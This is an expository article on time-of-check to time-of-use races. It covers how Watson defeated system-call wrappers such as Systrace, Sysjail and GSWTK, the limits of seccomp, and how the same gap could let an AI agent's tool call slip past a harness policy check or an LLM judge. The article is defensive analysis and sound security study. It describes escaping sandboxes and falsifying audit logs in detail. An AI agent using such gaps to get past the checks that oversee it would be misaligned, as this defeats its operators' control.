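# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps in system-call filtering and in AI agents' tool calls

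## What is the gap between a check and the use of what was checked?

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap is the interval between when a program checks something and when it acts on it, during which the thing can change. If it does change, the program acts on something it never checked. Security researchers described the flaw in the 1970s, after finding it in the operating systems of large shared computers. It has since been a recurring problem, particularly in filters that inspect a program's requests to the operating system and block the dangerous ones. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can read files, send messages or run commands at the model's request. Many agents have a check that allows or refuses each request before it runs, much as these filters do. Whether the agents' checks have the same flaw depends on how closely they match the filters.

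The plainest example involves files. On Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, some programs run with full administrator rights no matter who starts them. When such a program saves data in a file the user chooses, it should write only if the user could have written to that file without special rights. So the program checks the user's permission for the file with that name and, if the check succeeds, opens the file with that name and writes to it. Between the check and the opening, the name can come to refer to a different file, such as the system's password file. The check was correct for the old file, but the program can still open the new one because an administrator may open any file, and it then writes where the user has no right to write. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, treat this case as the archetype of the flaw. Several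 versions of xterm, a terminal program, had the flaw in the feature that logs a session to a file.

The trouble here comes from the name. A Unix path name such as "/tmp/X" is a set of directions, and the operating system follows the directions afresh each time a program uses them. Unix also has file descriptors, numbers that stand for one particular open file and stay attached to it. Bishop and Dilger work out which pairs of operations are at risk: two operations that both go by path name can end up at different files, while two that both go by descriptor cannot. They also show how little it takes to redirect a path. Write w(I, o) for the statement that some untrusted user can change what the name o refers to during the interval I. For a path that runs through directories d₁ to dₙ to a file f,

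w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f),

where ∨ means "or". One directory under the wrong person's control, anywhere along the path, is enough.

The length of the interval is the race window, because whoever wants to make the change has to win a race against the program.

### Processes, memory and system calls

The filters on operating-system requests have a version of this problem that involves memory, and it takes a little vocabulary to see it.

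The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and can read and write all of the computer's memory. A process is a running program together with the memory the kernel has set aside for it, and one process cannot normally read or write another's memory.

A process may have several threads, each a separate run through the program's instructions. Threads can run at the same time on different processor cores or take turns on one. All threads in a process use the same memory, so one thread can overwrite a value that another is about to use. Separate processes can also do this to each other if they have set up shared memory, which both can access.

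A register is a slot in the processor that holds one small value, such as a number. Each thread has its own register contents, which other threads ordinarily cannot overwrite. A pointer is a number that gives the location of another value in memory.

A process cannot open a file or contact another computer by itself. It has to make a system call to request that the kernel do it. The process usually puts the number of the operation it needs into a register, puts the arguments (which file, which address) into other registers, and hands control to the kernel. A file path is too long for a register, so the process leaves the text of the path in its own memory and puts a pointer to it in the register.

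Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* distinguishes direct arguments from indirect ones. A direct argument is a value that the process passes itself, such as a process ID. The kernel copies it once, on entry, so a filter at that point inspects the same copy that the kernel will use. An indirect argument is passed as a pointer to data in the process's memory. The filter follows the pointer and copies the data to inspect it, and the kernel later follows the same pointer and makes its own copy to use. Between the two copies, another thread can change the data. The pointer is safe because it is itself a direct argument, but the data it points to is not. Much of what security policies need to check is passed indirectly. Watson lists file paths, network addresses, group memberships and resource limits, and used this gap to defeat three real filters.

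The memory version appeared in print first. In *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (1976), a study of three commercial systems for the US National Bureau of Standards, Abbott, Chin and colleagues describe a "timing window" between the moment the operating system verifies a parameter and the moment it fetches that parameter from shared storage for use. They note that people sometimes called this the "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem, so the name was already in use. The window existed because systems then let a user run two activities at once in the same memory. For example, a program could start a data transfer and keep computing while it ran.

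Two years later Carlstedt (1978), in *Protection Errors in Operating Systems*, reported a similar case, in which a user could have a system routine's parameters overwritten after the routine validated them but before it used them. He wrote that the error could not arise if programs could pass parameters only by value, never as pointers. In Watson's terms, that makes every argument direct. (Seccomp, the filter built into Linux, takes a related approach by looking only at register values.) Carlstedt explained that such errors survive for so long because they seldom occur by accident, since two operations have to touch the same data within a very short time, and because they look like hardware faults when they do occur. This obscurity also makes them attractive to attackers.

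In the memory case, the bytes of the argument change between check and use, which Watson calls a syntactic race. In the file example, the bytes remain "/tmp/X" but the file they refer to changes, which makes it a semantic race. A system call that opens a file is exposed to both, because the text of the path can change in memory and the file it refers to can change on disk.

### How a tool call reaches execution

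A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and gives its arguments in a format the developers defined. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, extracts the tool call from the model's output and parses it into a data structure containing the function name and arguments. A policy check then allows or refuses the call. The check may be a fixed rule, a second language model, or a person who reads the request and clicks a button. If the check allows the call, an executor carries it out. The executor can be a function inside the harness or a service on someone else's computer. The result goes back to the model as text, and the model writes its next call.

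Say an agent tidying a project folder writes a call to a file-deleting tool with the argument "reports/draft.txt". The harness parses the call, and a rule confirms that the path is in a folder the agent may change. The executor then deletes whatever file is at that path when it runs.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied the idea of a TOCTOU gap to agents. Their gap lies between two successive tool calls. The agent reads the state of something, such as a calendar or a file, with one call and acts on it with the next, assuming that nothing has changed in between. The model does the checking in this case. The closer parallel to a system-call filter is a gap inside a single tool call, between the policy check and the executor. One of the defenses Lilienthal and Hong built works at that point. It monitors the sequence of calls and halts the next one before it runs if the sequence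 matches a pattern marked as risky.

Watson used "direct" and "indirect" in writing about registers and memory, so applying them to tool calls stretches the terms, though in a natural way. The full text of an email, written out in the call, is a direct argument. A file path, a web address or the ID number of a saved draft is an indirect one, since it only gives the location of the real content. In a system call, a file path is indirect twice over, because the register points to the text of the path and the text points to the file. In a tool call, the text of the path is in the call itself, so the first step seems to drop out. That holds only if the executor uses the same parsed call as the policy check and nothing rewrites it in between, which depends on the harness and isn't guaranteed by the format.

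### Four conditions for the same structure

It is easy to see a likeness between a tool call and a system call, since both are requests that pass a check and then run. A sharper test comes from the way the early researchers described such errors. Carlstedt, Bisbey and Popek (1975), in *Pattern-Directed Protection Evaluation*, proposed writing down a security error as a minimal set of conditions, minimal in the sense that removing any one of them removes the error. Bishop and Dilger use two for their file flaws. There must be an interval between two operations of which the second relies on the first, and an attacker must be able to upset, within that interval, what the program took for granted. Dividing these a little more finely gives four:

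1. The software reads the value twice, once for the check and once for the use.
2. Between the two readings, the value sits where someone other than the checker can write.
3. A party with a reason to change the value can act in that interval.
4. Nothing compares the two readings.

A tool-call check has the same structure as a vulnerable system-call filter if all four conditions hold for it. "Reading" has to include following a name to the thing it names, because otherwise the conditions would not cover the file example.

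The conditions are useful mainly because each one suggests a repair. Carlstedt's repair is to pass values and never pointers, which removes the double reading. Bishop and Dilger observe that their example would be harmless if the file were in a directory the attacker could not alter, because the attacker would then have nowhere to write. Comparing the two readings also works, provided that the comparison includes the reading the program actually uses. If the software compares two copies and then fetches the value a third time, there is still a gap between the comparison and the third fetch.

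The condition about a party with a reason is the least clear-cut of the four, because Lilienthal and Hong's definition of the agent version counts changes by any outside process, hostile or not. If a colleague moves a meeting after the agent looks up the time but before it sends the invitation, the invitation will have the wrong time. But nobody has bypassed a policy, and a request filter is there to prevent such bypasses. The length of the race window is not one of the conditions, because a shorter window makes the race harder to win but does not remove the gap.

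### What a filter on requests is supposed to be

The standard for such filters comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report for the US Air Force. The Air Force needed people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel worried that a malicious user with authorized access could write programs to take it over. Designers of existing systems had included controls to contain accidents, not to stop malicious users. The panel therefore proposed the reference monitor, which would check every reference a program makes to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do.

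Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the validating. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can switch off the protection. The system must always invoke it, and any program that can skip it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. The report applies these requirements to the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer of the time, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but this confinement was mostly off while the operating system worked on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the mechanism, it fails the third requirement, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far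 too many to verify.

As Watson points out, a system-call filter runs under the kernel's own protection, sits on the path of the system calls, and stays simple because it leaves the rest of the kernel alone. It looks the same as a reference monitor in a diagram, but he calls the likeness misleading. The filter inspects one copy of an indirect argument and the kernel acts on another. So a filter can be tamper-proof, run on every call and be small enough to verify, and still approve a value that the kernel never uses. One might count this as a failure of "always invoked", because the kernel's second reading is a reference that nobody validated. Anderson's wording supports that view, since he writes of validating each reference.

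The policy check in an agent's harness has the same job and must meet the same requirements. It is always invoked only if the harness offers no other route to the executor. Whether it is small enough to verify depends on the kind of check. A person can verify a short list of permitted folders in an afternoon, but a second language model acting as judge is far too large for the complete analysis and testing that Anderson had in mind.

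## How does changing memory after the check defeat a system-call filter?

The filters Watson defeated in 2007 were system-call wrappers. A wrapper is code inside the kernel that takes control whenever a process makes a system call. It can refuse the call or change its arguments before the kernel does the work, and it can write a log entry or change the result afterwards. Developers liked wrappers because they could add one to an operating system without changing the rest of it or even having its source code. Much commercial anti-virus software used them.

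The gap exists because the wrapper and the kernel copy an indirect argument separately. The wrapper can't use the kernel's copy, because the kernel fetches a path only when the code that opens files needs it, after the wrapper has run. It also can't pass on its own copy, because the kernel's code requires a pointer into the process's memory. A programmer who had worked on GSWTK, one of the wrapper systems in Watson's study, explained this in the comments on Edge's *Exploiting races in system call wrappers* (2007).

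### A known flaw

Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, described the problem from experience with Janus, a tool he helped build for confining untrusted programs. Janus has a small kernel module that intercepts a system call, puts the caller to sleep and has a separate process check the call's arguments against a policy. In Garfinkel's example, the policy lets a program read only one harmless file. The program tries to open that file, and Janus allows the call. Before the kernel fetches the path, another process that shares the program's memory changes the path to that of the system's password file, so the kernel opens the password file instead. Putting the caller to sleep does not prevent this, because the other process keeps running.

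Provos (2003), in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*, pointed out the same gap in Systrace, a similar system of his own. He proposed that Systrace keep the arguments it had checked in a kernel buffer that the process could read but not alter, and that the kernel use those. But the Systrace that Watson tested on OpenBSD and NetBSD, two free Unix-like systems, put the checked arguments in the process's own memory. After Watson's paper came out, Provos wrote in *Evading System Sandbox Containment* that his prototype had avoided the problem and that he hoped both systems would soon adopt the buffer. A reader commenting on OSNews' *cambridge researcher breaks opennetbsd systrace* quoted a warning from the Systrace manual's list of known bugs that processes sharing all their memory might be able to replace arguments after the check.

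So the flaw was already known by 2007, but there was no good evidence of how easily an attacker could use it. Watson called the earlier discussions, including his own, cursory.

### The Sysjail example

Sysjail is a set of Systrace rules that confines processes to a "jail" with its own network address. It was meant to hold even processes with full administrator rights, so a way to escape it was especially serious.

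Watson's example concerns bind, the system call a program uses to claim a network address for receiving connections. The address is an indirect argument. Sysjail accepts an address that belongs to the jail, and it also accepts the wildcard 0.0.0.0, which stands for every address the machine has. If a program in the jail asks for the wildcard, Sysjail overwrites it with the jail's own address and lets the call continue. Watson (2014), in *Concurrency and security*, a set of lecture slides, shows what happens when two processes share the memory that holds the address:

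| Step | Who acts | What it does | Address in memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First process | Writes the wildcard and calls bind | 0.0.0.0 |
| 2 | Sysjail | Reads the address and accepts it | 0.0.0.0 |
| 3 | Sysjail | Writes the jail's address in its place | 192.168.100.20 |
| 4 | Second process | Writes the wildcard back | 0.0.0.0 |
| 5 | Kernel | Reads the address and binds to it | 0.0.0.0 |

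Sysjail applies its rule correctly at steps 2 and 3, but the program can still receive connections on every address of the machine. This happens because nothing compares the reading at step 2 with the reading at step 5.

The 2007 paper describes a simpler version without the substitution. The first process supplies an address that Sysjail permits, the second process overwrites it with another after the check, and the kernel binds to the new address.

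### Checks, logs and substitutions

Watson classifies races by what the wrapper was doing when the attacker interfered, and these two versions are different kinds. The simpler one is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race, in which the attacker gets around an access rule. For instance, one GSWTK wrapper lets a process start only the programs listed in a database. If the attacker swaps the program's name during the check, an unlisted program can run.

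The version in the table is a time-of-replacement-to-time-of-use race. The wrapper replaces the original value with a safe one, and the attacker undoes the replacement before the kernel reads the value. Any wrapper that substitutes values is vulnerable to this. Another GSWTK wrapper encrypts what a process writes to certain files by replacing the plain data with encrypted data, and the same race leaves the data unencrypted on the disk.

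Watson's third kind is the time-of-audit-to-time-of-use race, where the attacker falsifies a record. In this race, the kernel may read the argument before the wrapper does. One GSWTK wrapper monitors a mail server and raises an alarm if the server opens a file outside its usual set, but it reads the file's path after the kernel has used it. In Watson's example, the kernel opens a user's mail-forwarding file, the attacker then changes the path in memory, and the wrapper records that the server opened the inbox. No access rule has failed, because the wrapper only monitors the server, but the log is wrong and will mislead an investigator who relies on it. Watson knew of no earlier research on the audit and replacement forms.

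All of these are syntactic races, since the bytes in memory change. In a semantic race, only the meaning of the bytes changes. Garfinkel's example uses a symbolic link, a file that contains only the path to another file. Janus follows the link to a permitted file and approves the call. Another process then points the link somewhere else, and the kernel follows it there.

Direct arguments are safe from syntactic races but still open to semantic ones, because threads can share one set of file descriptors. Garfinkel describes a case in which Janus approves an operation on descriptor 7 because it refers to a permitted type of network connection. Before the kernel performs the operation, another thread closes that connection and reassigns the number 7 to a connection of a different type. A descriptor is more dependable than a path only if no other thread can reassign it.

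Watson focused on syntactic races because they do not depend on the internals of a particular kernel or wrapper. He told The Register (2007) that he had used the same attack programs on Linux and three other operating systems.

### What Watson measured

Watson ran his experiments on a 3.2 GHz Intel Xeon processor. He tested GSWTK, a research toolkit that comes with a library of wrappers, on FreeBSD, another free Unix-like system. He tested Systrace on NetBSD and OpenBSD with two sets of rules, Sysjail and the set that a prerelease version of Sudo used to log the commands people ran. Sudo is a widely used program that lets people run approved commands with another user's rights. He also tested CerbNG, a rule-based filter for FreeBSD.

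He reported the race windows in processor cycles. The processor runs at 3.2 billion cycles a second, so dividing a window's cycle count by 3.2 billion gives its length in seconds.

| Filter | Where it decides | Race window in cycles | Race window in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSWTK | In the kernel | Often 5,000 to 15,000 | 1.6 to 4.7 microseconds |
| Systrace | In a separate process | Over 100,000 | Over 31 microseconds |
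| Systrace with Sudo's rules, for the call that starts a program | In a separate process | Over 430,000 | Over 0.13 milliseconds |

Systrace has longer windows because the computer has to switch from the calling process to a separate process that checks the call, and then back. Provos had measured this delay on an older 1.14 GHz machine. A very simple system call with no arguments to check took 0.35 microseconds without Systrace and 0.46 when the kernel part of Systrace handled the decision. When the separate process handled it, the call took 37.7 microseconds, about a hundred times as long as without Systrace.

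Watson reported a success rate of 100% across the packages, whether the window was short or long. In the interview, he gave somewhat larger figures for typical windows, about 30,000 cycles for wrappers that stay in the kernel and 500,000 or more for Systrace, and said the difference between the two hardly mattered. Both are very long compared with the time it takes to write to memory. The attacks also worked on single-processor machines, where the kernel and the attacking process have to take turns.

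The effects of the attacks depended on the rules. Watson escaped Sysjail's network restrictions. He put false command lines in Sudo's monitoring log, which hid everything the attacker did afterwards. He falsified CerbNG's command log in the same way, although CerbNG had defenses meant to stop such changes.

The success rate covers only the wrappers he attacked. For GSWTK, he tried the method on some wrappers and then inspected the others for the same flaw. Of the 23 available for Unix or for all platforms, 16 had at least one vulnerability. That count therefore comes partly from reading code, which is reasonable because the flaw is visible in a wrapper's structure.

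Watson names three wrappers that were immune to this attack. One counts system calls and another looks for suspicious sequences of them. Both use only the call's number, which is a direct argument. The third refuses all operations that need special privileges, using the kernel's own record of the process's rights, which the process cannot overwrite. None of the three reads the process's memory, so an attacker can't affect their decisions by changing it. However, they can't distinguish one file or network address from another, as many security policies require.

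The attacker must already be able to run code in a process that the wrapper confines, so someone who can only send messages to the machine from outside cannot use this attack. This requirement is only a weak limitation because wrappers exist largely to contain programs that an attacker may have taken over.

### Repairs that keep the wrapper

The obvious way to prevent changes to an argument during a call is to block writes to it until the call is over. Pawel Dawidek, one of CerbNG's developers, experimented with this by making the memory read-only. Processors protect memory in whole pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, so the protection also covers any other data on the same page. A thread that tries to update its own unrelated data there gets an unexpected error.

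The kernel also has to block every other way of changing that memory. The same physical page can be mapped at several addresses, perhaps in several processes, and each mapping needs protection. If the page is mapped from a file on disk, a program can change it by writing to the file. A process can also remove the protected page and put a writable one at the same address. Watson found that CerbNG protected some pages incorrectly and left race windows while copying arguments.

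*Domain Page-Table Isolation* (2021) describes a stricter form of the earlier idea. Its filter checks text arguments, such as paths, by first finding the memory page that holds them. One variant makes that page inaccessible to the program during the call, so that only the kernel can use it. The program regains access when the call ends, unless another running call still needs the page.

Another repair is to copy the argument somewhere safer before checking it. The version of Systrace that Watson tested copied arguments into the "stack gap", a reserved area of each process's memory. This might protect against a second process, but threads of the same process share all of its memory, including the stack gap. Watson found that on OpenBSD, even a process without threads could get around this protection by replacing the stack gap with shared memory.

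An early version of Janus used a similar area and made it read-only. The GSWTK programmer who commented on Edge's article considered that idea for wrappers and called it "just a band-aid", because the process could remove the protection and change the data anyway. Janus could prevent this because it also supervised the system calls that change memory protection, but only if it caught every such call. Garfinkel's group dropped the method because they were not confident enough that Janus would catch them all, or that the method would be fast enough.

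When a process makes a system call, the Janus module copies the arguments passed by pointer into a kernel buffer belonging to that thread and changes the pointers to refer to the buffer. The kernel and the process that decides whether to allow the call then read the same copy. Garfinkel was satisfied that no untrusted process could alter it, even one with several threads. This code made up about a quarter of the module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines. The method also created a new risk because it let the kernel fetch arguments from its own memory. If Janus ever failed to change a pointer, a program might gain unauthorized access to kernel memory.

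SLIC, an earlier research system, used a more general form of the same idea. It kept a copy of everything that the wrapper or the kernel read from a process's memory, and used that copy whenever either of them read it again. Watson objected to the overhead, since the kernel has to copy and store every indirect argument, and to the need to replace the kernel's own copying routines with ones that use the stored version. He also found that none of the protected systems correctly handled arguments that a single call both reads and writes. These drawbacks don't give an attacker a way past the checks. Of the repairs Watson reviewed, this approach, which Provos's buffer also used, seems the most likely to stop syntactic races.

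The objection about speed has weakened since then. *Midas* (Bhattacharyya, Tesic and Payer, 2022) changed the kernel so that every read of the same data during one system call returns the same value, and measured an average slowdown of 3.4% across two sets of benchmarks. On programs that make many system calls, the slowdown ranged from 0.2% to 14%. *SafeFetch*, from 2024, stores the data that each call fetches and reuses it if the kernel asks again. Its design assumes that most calls fetch so little data that copying it takes little time, and the measured slowdown was 4.4% on a benchmark of basic operating-system functions. Both projects aim to protect the kernel from bugs in which its own code reads a value twice and assumes that it has not changed. The same pattern occurs when a wrapper reads a value to check it and the kernel then reads it again.

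Lee Badger, who had worked on GSWTK, suggested that the wrapper leave the arguments alone, check afterwards what the call had done, and repair any damage. But some calls are hard to undo. The wrapper would detect a connection to a forbidden computer only after the program had made it, and might not be able to recover a deleted file. The later check is also open to a race, as the mail-server example shows.

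### What the repairs leave open

Freezing or copying an argument's bytes does not prevent semantic races. Janus, for example, protected arguments in a kernel buffer, even in programs with several threads. But Garfinkel reported that Janus still did not support such programs, because threads could change what an approved argument referred to. They could reassign a descriptor, as with descriptor 7, or change the directory from which the kernel resolves a relative path.

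Garfinkel also recounts three attempts to deal with symbolic links by banning risky operations. The first was to stop a confined program from creating links to restricted files, but that did nothing about links that already existed or that other programs had made. The second was to also ban renaming links, but the program could still rename the directories that contained them. The third was to refuse any path that ended in a link, which failed because a link can also occur earlier in a path.

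People disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Re: fanotify as syscalls* (2009), a discussion of how anti-virus programs should monitor files on Linux, Andreas Gruenbacher called such races the "fatal flaw" of intercepting system calls, since nothing guarantees that two lookups of the same path will reach the same file. Davide Libenzi questioned the word "fatal" and considered the problem a corner case that the anti-malware industry had lived with for a long time. The industry had lived with it, but that is weak evidence of safety. A year later, the consulting firm Matousec reported that similar races could defeat 35 Windows anti-virus products it had examined.

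Watson concluded that the check should move into the kernel, next to the operation it controls, or that the kernel should receive all of a call's arguments together as one message. Sysjail's developers withdrew their software after his paper, according to a news summary that Spitzer (2007), in *Cambridge Researcher Breaks OpenBSD Systrace*, forwarded to a mailing list. NetBSD removed Systrace at the end of 2007, while OpenBSD kept it until 2016. In a 2015 review of Systrace, OpenBSD listed its TOCTOU problems with pointer arguments and counted one success in over ten years of use, a sandbox for the part of the OpenSSH remote-login program that runs before a user has logged in.

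## Why does seccomp refuse to follow pointers, and what does that cost?

Seccomp, the filter built into Linux, runs inside the kernel on every system call, as Watson's wrappers did. But a seccomp filter never reads the process's memory, so overwriting that memory after the check doesn't defeat it.

A process uses seccomp to give up system calls it doesn't need. Kerrisk (2025), in *Seccomp*, a set of course slides, counts about 400 system calls in Linux and says most programs use only a small subset. Someone who takes over a program can use any of the other calls to attack the kernel. So browsers such as Chrome and Firefox install a seccomp filter before running code they don't trust, and so does Docker, which runs programs in containers (groups of processes that have their own view of the computer but share the kernel with everything else on the machine). Nobody can remove a filter once it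 is in place, and any process that the filtered process starts inherits it.

### What a filter can read

For each system call, the kernel gives the filter a read-only record of 64 bytes:

| Field | What it holds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Call number | Which operation the process wants | 4 bytes |
| Architecture | Which set of calling rules the number belongs to | 4 bytes |
| Instruction pointer | Where in the program the call came from | 8 bytes |
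| Arguments | Six register values | 48 bytes |

Some processors support several system-call conventions, and the same call number can mean different operations under each, so a filter that ignores the architecture field may block the wrong call.

The filter is a short program in classic BPF (Berkeley Packet Filter), a language from 1992 for filtering network packets. It can load a field from the record, compare it with a constant and return a verdict, such as allowing the call, making it fail with an error or killing the process. It can have at most 4,096 instructions and can only jump forward, so it always finishes. It keeps no state between calls. It also has no instruction for following a pointer, so if an argument is a pointer, the filter can read the address but not the data stored there.

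The values seccomp can read are safe from a syntactic race. The kernel saves the calling thread's registers on entry, and both the filter's record and the code that carries out the call use those saved values. Other threads can't reach the saved registers, so the second of the four conditions, that someone else can write to the value, isn't met. A debugger can, however, change the registers of a program it has stopped. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, warns sandbox developers not to allow the debugging interface without extreme care.

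According to the Linux kernel documentation, seccomp's design makes the TOCTOU attacks that affected older filters impossible, because seccomp filters can't follow pointers and so can only evaluate the arguments directly. People often assume the gap is still there, which may be because a later feature lets a filter pass a call to a supervisor, a separate process that can read the caller's memory. Changes in memory don't affect a plain filter, but semantic races still can. If a filter allows an operation only on descriptor 7, another thread can still make 7 refer to something else, as in Garfinkel's example.

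The same page states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." A filter reduces the amount of kernel code a hostile program can reach, and so the number of kernel bugs it can exploit. It can't express a rule such as "this program may read only its own folder", because the path is in memory, which the filter can't read. If a filter allows reading files at all, the process can read every file it already has permission to read.

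A program can get around this only for paths that it knows before it installs the filter. A pointer's address is itself a direct argument, so the program can put a fixed path in read-only memory, block the system calls that could change that memory, and have the filter accept only that address. According to a commenter in the discussion that DemiMarie (2025) started with *clone3() + seccomp = bad*, the sandbox of the Tor anonymity software allows particular paths this way.

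### Flags that moved into memory

Seccomp filters have never been able to check paths, but they used to be able to check flags. A flag is a single bit that switches an option on or off, and a register can hold many of them. Over the last few years, kernel developers have moved the flags of some important system calls from registers into memory, where filters can't read them.

The system call openat opens a file, given a starting directory, a pointer to the path, flags and, for a new file, permissions. The flags specify whether to open the file for reading or writing and whether to create it if it doesn't exist. In one of Kerrisk's examples, a filter kills the process if the "create" flag is set, returns an error if the flags request write access, and otherwise allows the call. His test program opened a file for reading, then tried twice to open it with write access and got an error each time.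 When it tried to create the file, the kernel killed the process. The filter couldn't check which file was involved, but it could still make the process read-only.

The newer openat2 does the same job with more options. Its arguments are the starting directory, a pointer to the path, a pointer to a structure (a block of memory with named fields) and the structure's size. The structure holds the flags, the permissions and a new field that controls how the kernel follows the path. A filter sees the structure's address and size but not its contents, so it can't tell whether the program is opening the file to read or write. Kerrisk's filter therefore has no equivalent for openat2, because a filter can only allow the call with any flags or block it completely.

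Clone and clone3, which create new processes and threads, differ in the same way:

| System call | Where its flags are | What a filter can do |
|---|---|---|
| openat | In a register | Allow reading and refuse writing |
| openat2 | In a structure in memory | Allow every use or none |
| clone | In a register | Allow new threads and refuse new namespaces |
| clone3 | In a structure in memory | Allow every use or none |

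A namespace gives a process its own view of part of the system, such as the network. Some sandboxes have to stop the programs inside them from creating new namespaces.

The developers had good reason to make the change, because clone had run out of room for flags. Brauner (2019), in *[TECH TOPIC] seccomp*, explained that clone3, which he designed, put them in a structure that could grow. Other developers had objected that seccomp wouldn't be able to filter it, but it went into the kernel anyway. Brauner thought it was worth designing system calls that seccomp could handle, as long as this didn't stop developers from making them extensible.

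Sandboxes usually report that clone3 doesn't exist, so the standard library falls back to clone, whose flags the filter can check. This is safe, but the program loses whatever only clone3 offers. In the 2025 discussion, DemiMarie wanted ordinary applications to avoid clone3 until someone fixed the problem. Another commenter refused to "slow innovation for everyone" for the sake of what he considered outdated security products.

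Programs can use the new field in openat2 to stop the kernel from following symbolic links, or to keep the whole path inside a given directory, which helps against the semantic races that Janus never solved. But seccomp filters can't read this field because it is behind a pointer. Sarai (2024) explained in *seccomp filtering for struct pointers* that the filters used by containers and hardened programs make these security features hard to adopt. He named systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, as a particular case.

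### Copying the structure once

Kernel developers call the missing ability "deep argument inspection". Brauner's 2019 message opened a long discussion of it, and Andy Lutomirski replied with a design in which each system call could opt in. The kernel would copy the structure from the process's memory, run a filter on the copy, and carry out the call from that copy. It would therefore read the process's memory only once, much as Janus did with its kernel buffer.

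The proposal needn't add much copying. As Jake Edge pointed out in a 2019 comment thread on it, system calls already copy such arguments before using them, so the kernel would only have to copy them earlier. Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, liked the idea of opting in. But a conference session he and Brauner led that September ended without a decision, according to Edge's *Deep argument inspection for seccomp* (2019).

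By 2020, Cook had narrowed the goal to covering only calls like openat2 and clone3, whose structures follow a common pattern. Edge (2020), in *Seccomp and deep argument inspection*, quotes him on a "grudging consensus" that covering every system call would cause great disruption for very little gain. Some calls take linked lists of structures with no fixed limit on their length, so the kernel would need a separate description of how to copy each kind of argument.

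Cook also gave up on checking paths. His slides, *seccomp feature development*, describe path names as "not stable handles", since the file at a path can change during the call. Copying the path would keep its text from changing after the check, but the path could still lead to a different file. Flags don't have this problem, because a "create" flag means the same thing at the check and at the use. In *Re: seccomp feature development*, Jann Horn suggested that a filter could avoid checking paths if it made openat2 the only call that accepts them and required the option that confines it to one directory. But openat2 receives that option in a structure passed by pointer, so his suggestion also depends on deep argument inspection.

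Even the narrower plan ran into trouble, partly because the structures grow. Developers add new fields at the end, and a zero in a new field means that the program isn't using the feature. This lets old programs run on new kernels and new programs run on old ones. But a filter's author may have known only an early version of the structure. A filter that ignores fields it doesn't know may approve something dangerous, but one that rejects every structure longer than expected blocks harmless programs whose extra fields are all zero.

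Horn wanted an instruction that would test whether everything after a certain point was zero. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, ruled that out because "cbpf is frozen", meaning that nobody can add instructions to classic BPF. The kernel therefore has to do the test itself and present the result in a form that existing instructions can handle.

Some structures also contain pointers to further data, so copying the first structure leaves the same problem for the data they point to. Linus Torvalds, who has the final say over what goes into Linux, dismissed this concern. Torvalds (2020), in *[TECH TOPIC] seccomp feature development*, asked for real examples of where it mattered for security and wrote of pointers to pointers: "They exist. Deal with it." Cook seemed relieved, since this made the design much simpler. Refusing to follow these nested pointers probably limits filters only slightly,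 because a feature that needs a second pointer usually has a flag in the first structure, and a filter could refuse that flag.

The most developed version of the plan is in Sarai's 2024 slides, *seccomp × pointers*. If the process has a filter, the kernel copies the structure on entry and adds its contents to the end of the filter's record. Because later versions of a structure may add fields, the kernel also records an "effective size", the smallest valid size that includes all the nonzero data. For example, the openat2 structure has three 8-byte fields, 24 bytes in all. If a later version adds a fourth 8-byte field and a program passes all 32 bytes with the last 8 set to zero, the effective size is still 24, so an old filter can check the call as usual. If the program uses the new field, the effective size becomes 32 and the old filter can refuse the call. A separate marker indicates data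 beyond what the kernel itself understands.

Sarai called much of this "very hand-wavy". He had not worked out how the kernel should verify a filter in advance when the record's length varies from call to call. In August 2025, he wrote in the clone3 discussion that he hadn't had time to finish and hoped to return to it in the coming months. The kernel documentation still describes filters that can't follow pointers. Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v5 0/7] seccomp* addresses pointer arguments, but only for calls that a supervisor approves.

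### Would a richer filter language help?

Extended BPF (eBPF), the successor to classic BPF, can store data between runs and call selected kernel functions, including some that read a process's memory. The kernel translates seccomp filters into eBPF to make them run faster, but people writing filters can't use these extra features.

The best argument for allowing eBPF filters is that they can remember earlier calls. In *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF*, Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2023) give the example of software that starts a container. It installs the filter before making the system call that starts the contained program, so the filter must allow that call. A classic filter can't count, so it must keep allowing the call for as long as the container runs, whereas an eBPF filter could allow it only once. They also tested six server programs with separate rules for starting up and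 for serving requests. Their filters allowed 33.6% to 55.4% fewer system calls during start-up than classic filters did.

None of this closes the TOCTOU gap. Zhu (2021) proposed eBPF filters for the kernel but warned against using them for policies that depend on memory contents. Jia and colleagues agreed that eBPF's existing functions for reading memory were unsafe for this purpose. They wrote new ones that either copy the data to memory only the kernel can reach or block the process from changing the original. Copying works only if the system call then uses the copy, as in Lutomirski's design, and blocking writes brings back CerbNG's difficulties.

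Cook has opposed moving seccomp filters to eBPF since at least 2018. He considered eBPF a fast-moving target and wanted "absolutely zero surprises" in seccomp, and the change would expose filters to far more kernel code. Another obstacle is that many systems let only administrators load eBPF programs, while a browser has to be able to confine itself without special rights. Lutomirski (2021), in *[RFC PATCH bpf-next seccomp 00/12] eBPF seccomp filters*, distinguished using the eBPF language from allowing its stateful features, which seems right, since most of the risk comes from those features. The choice of language is secondary for deep argument inspection, because eBPF would make growing structures easier to handle, but the safety comes from having the filter and the kernel use a single copy of the arguments.

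### A route around the filter

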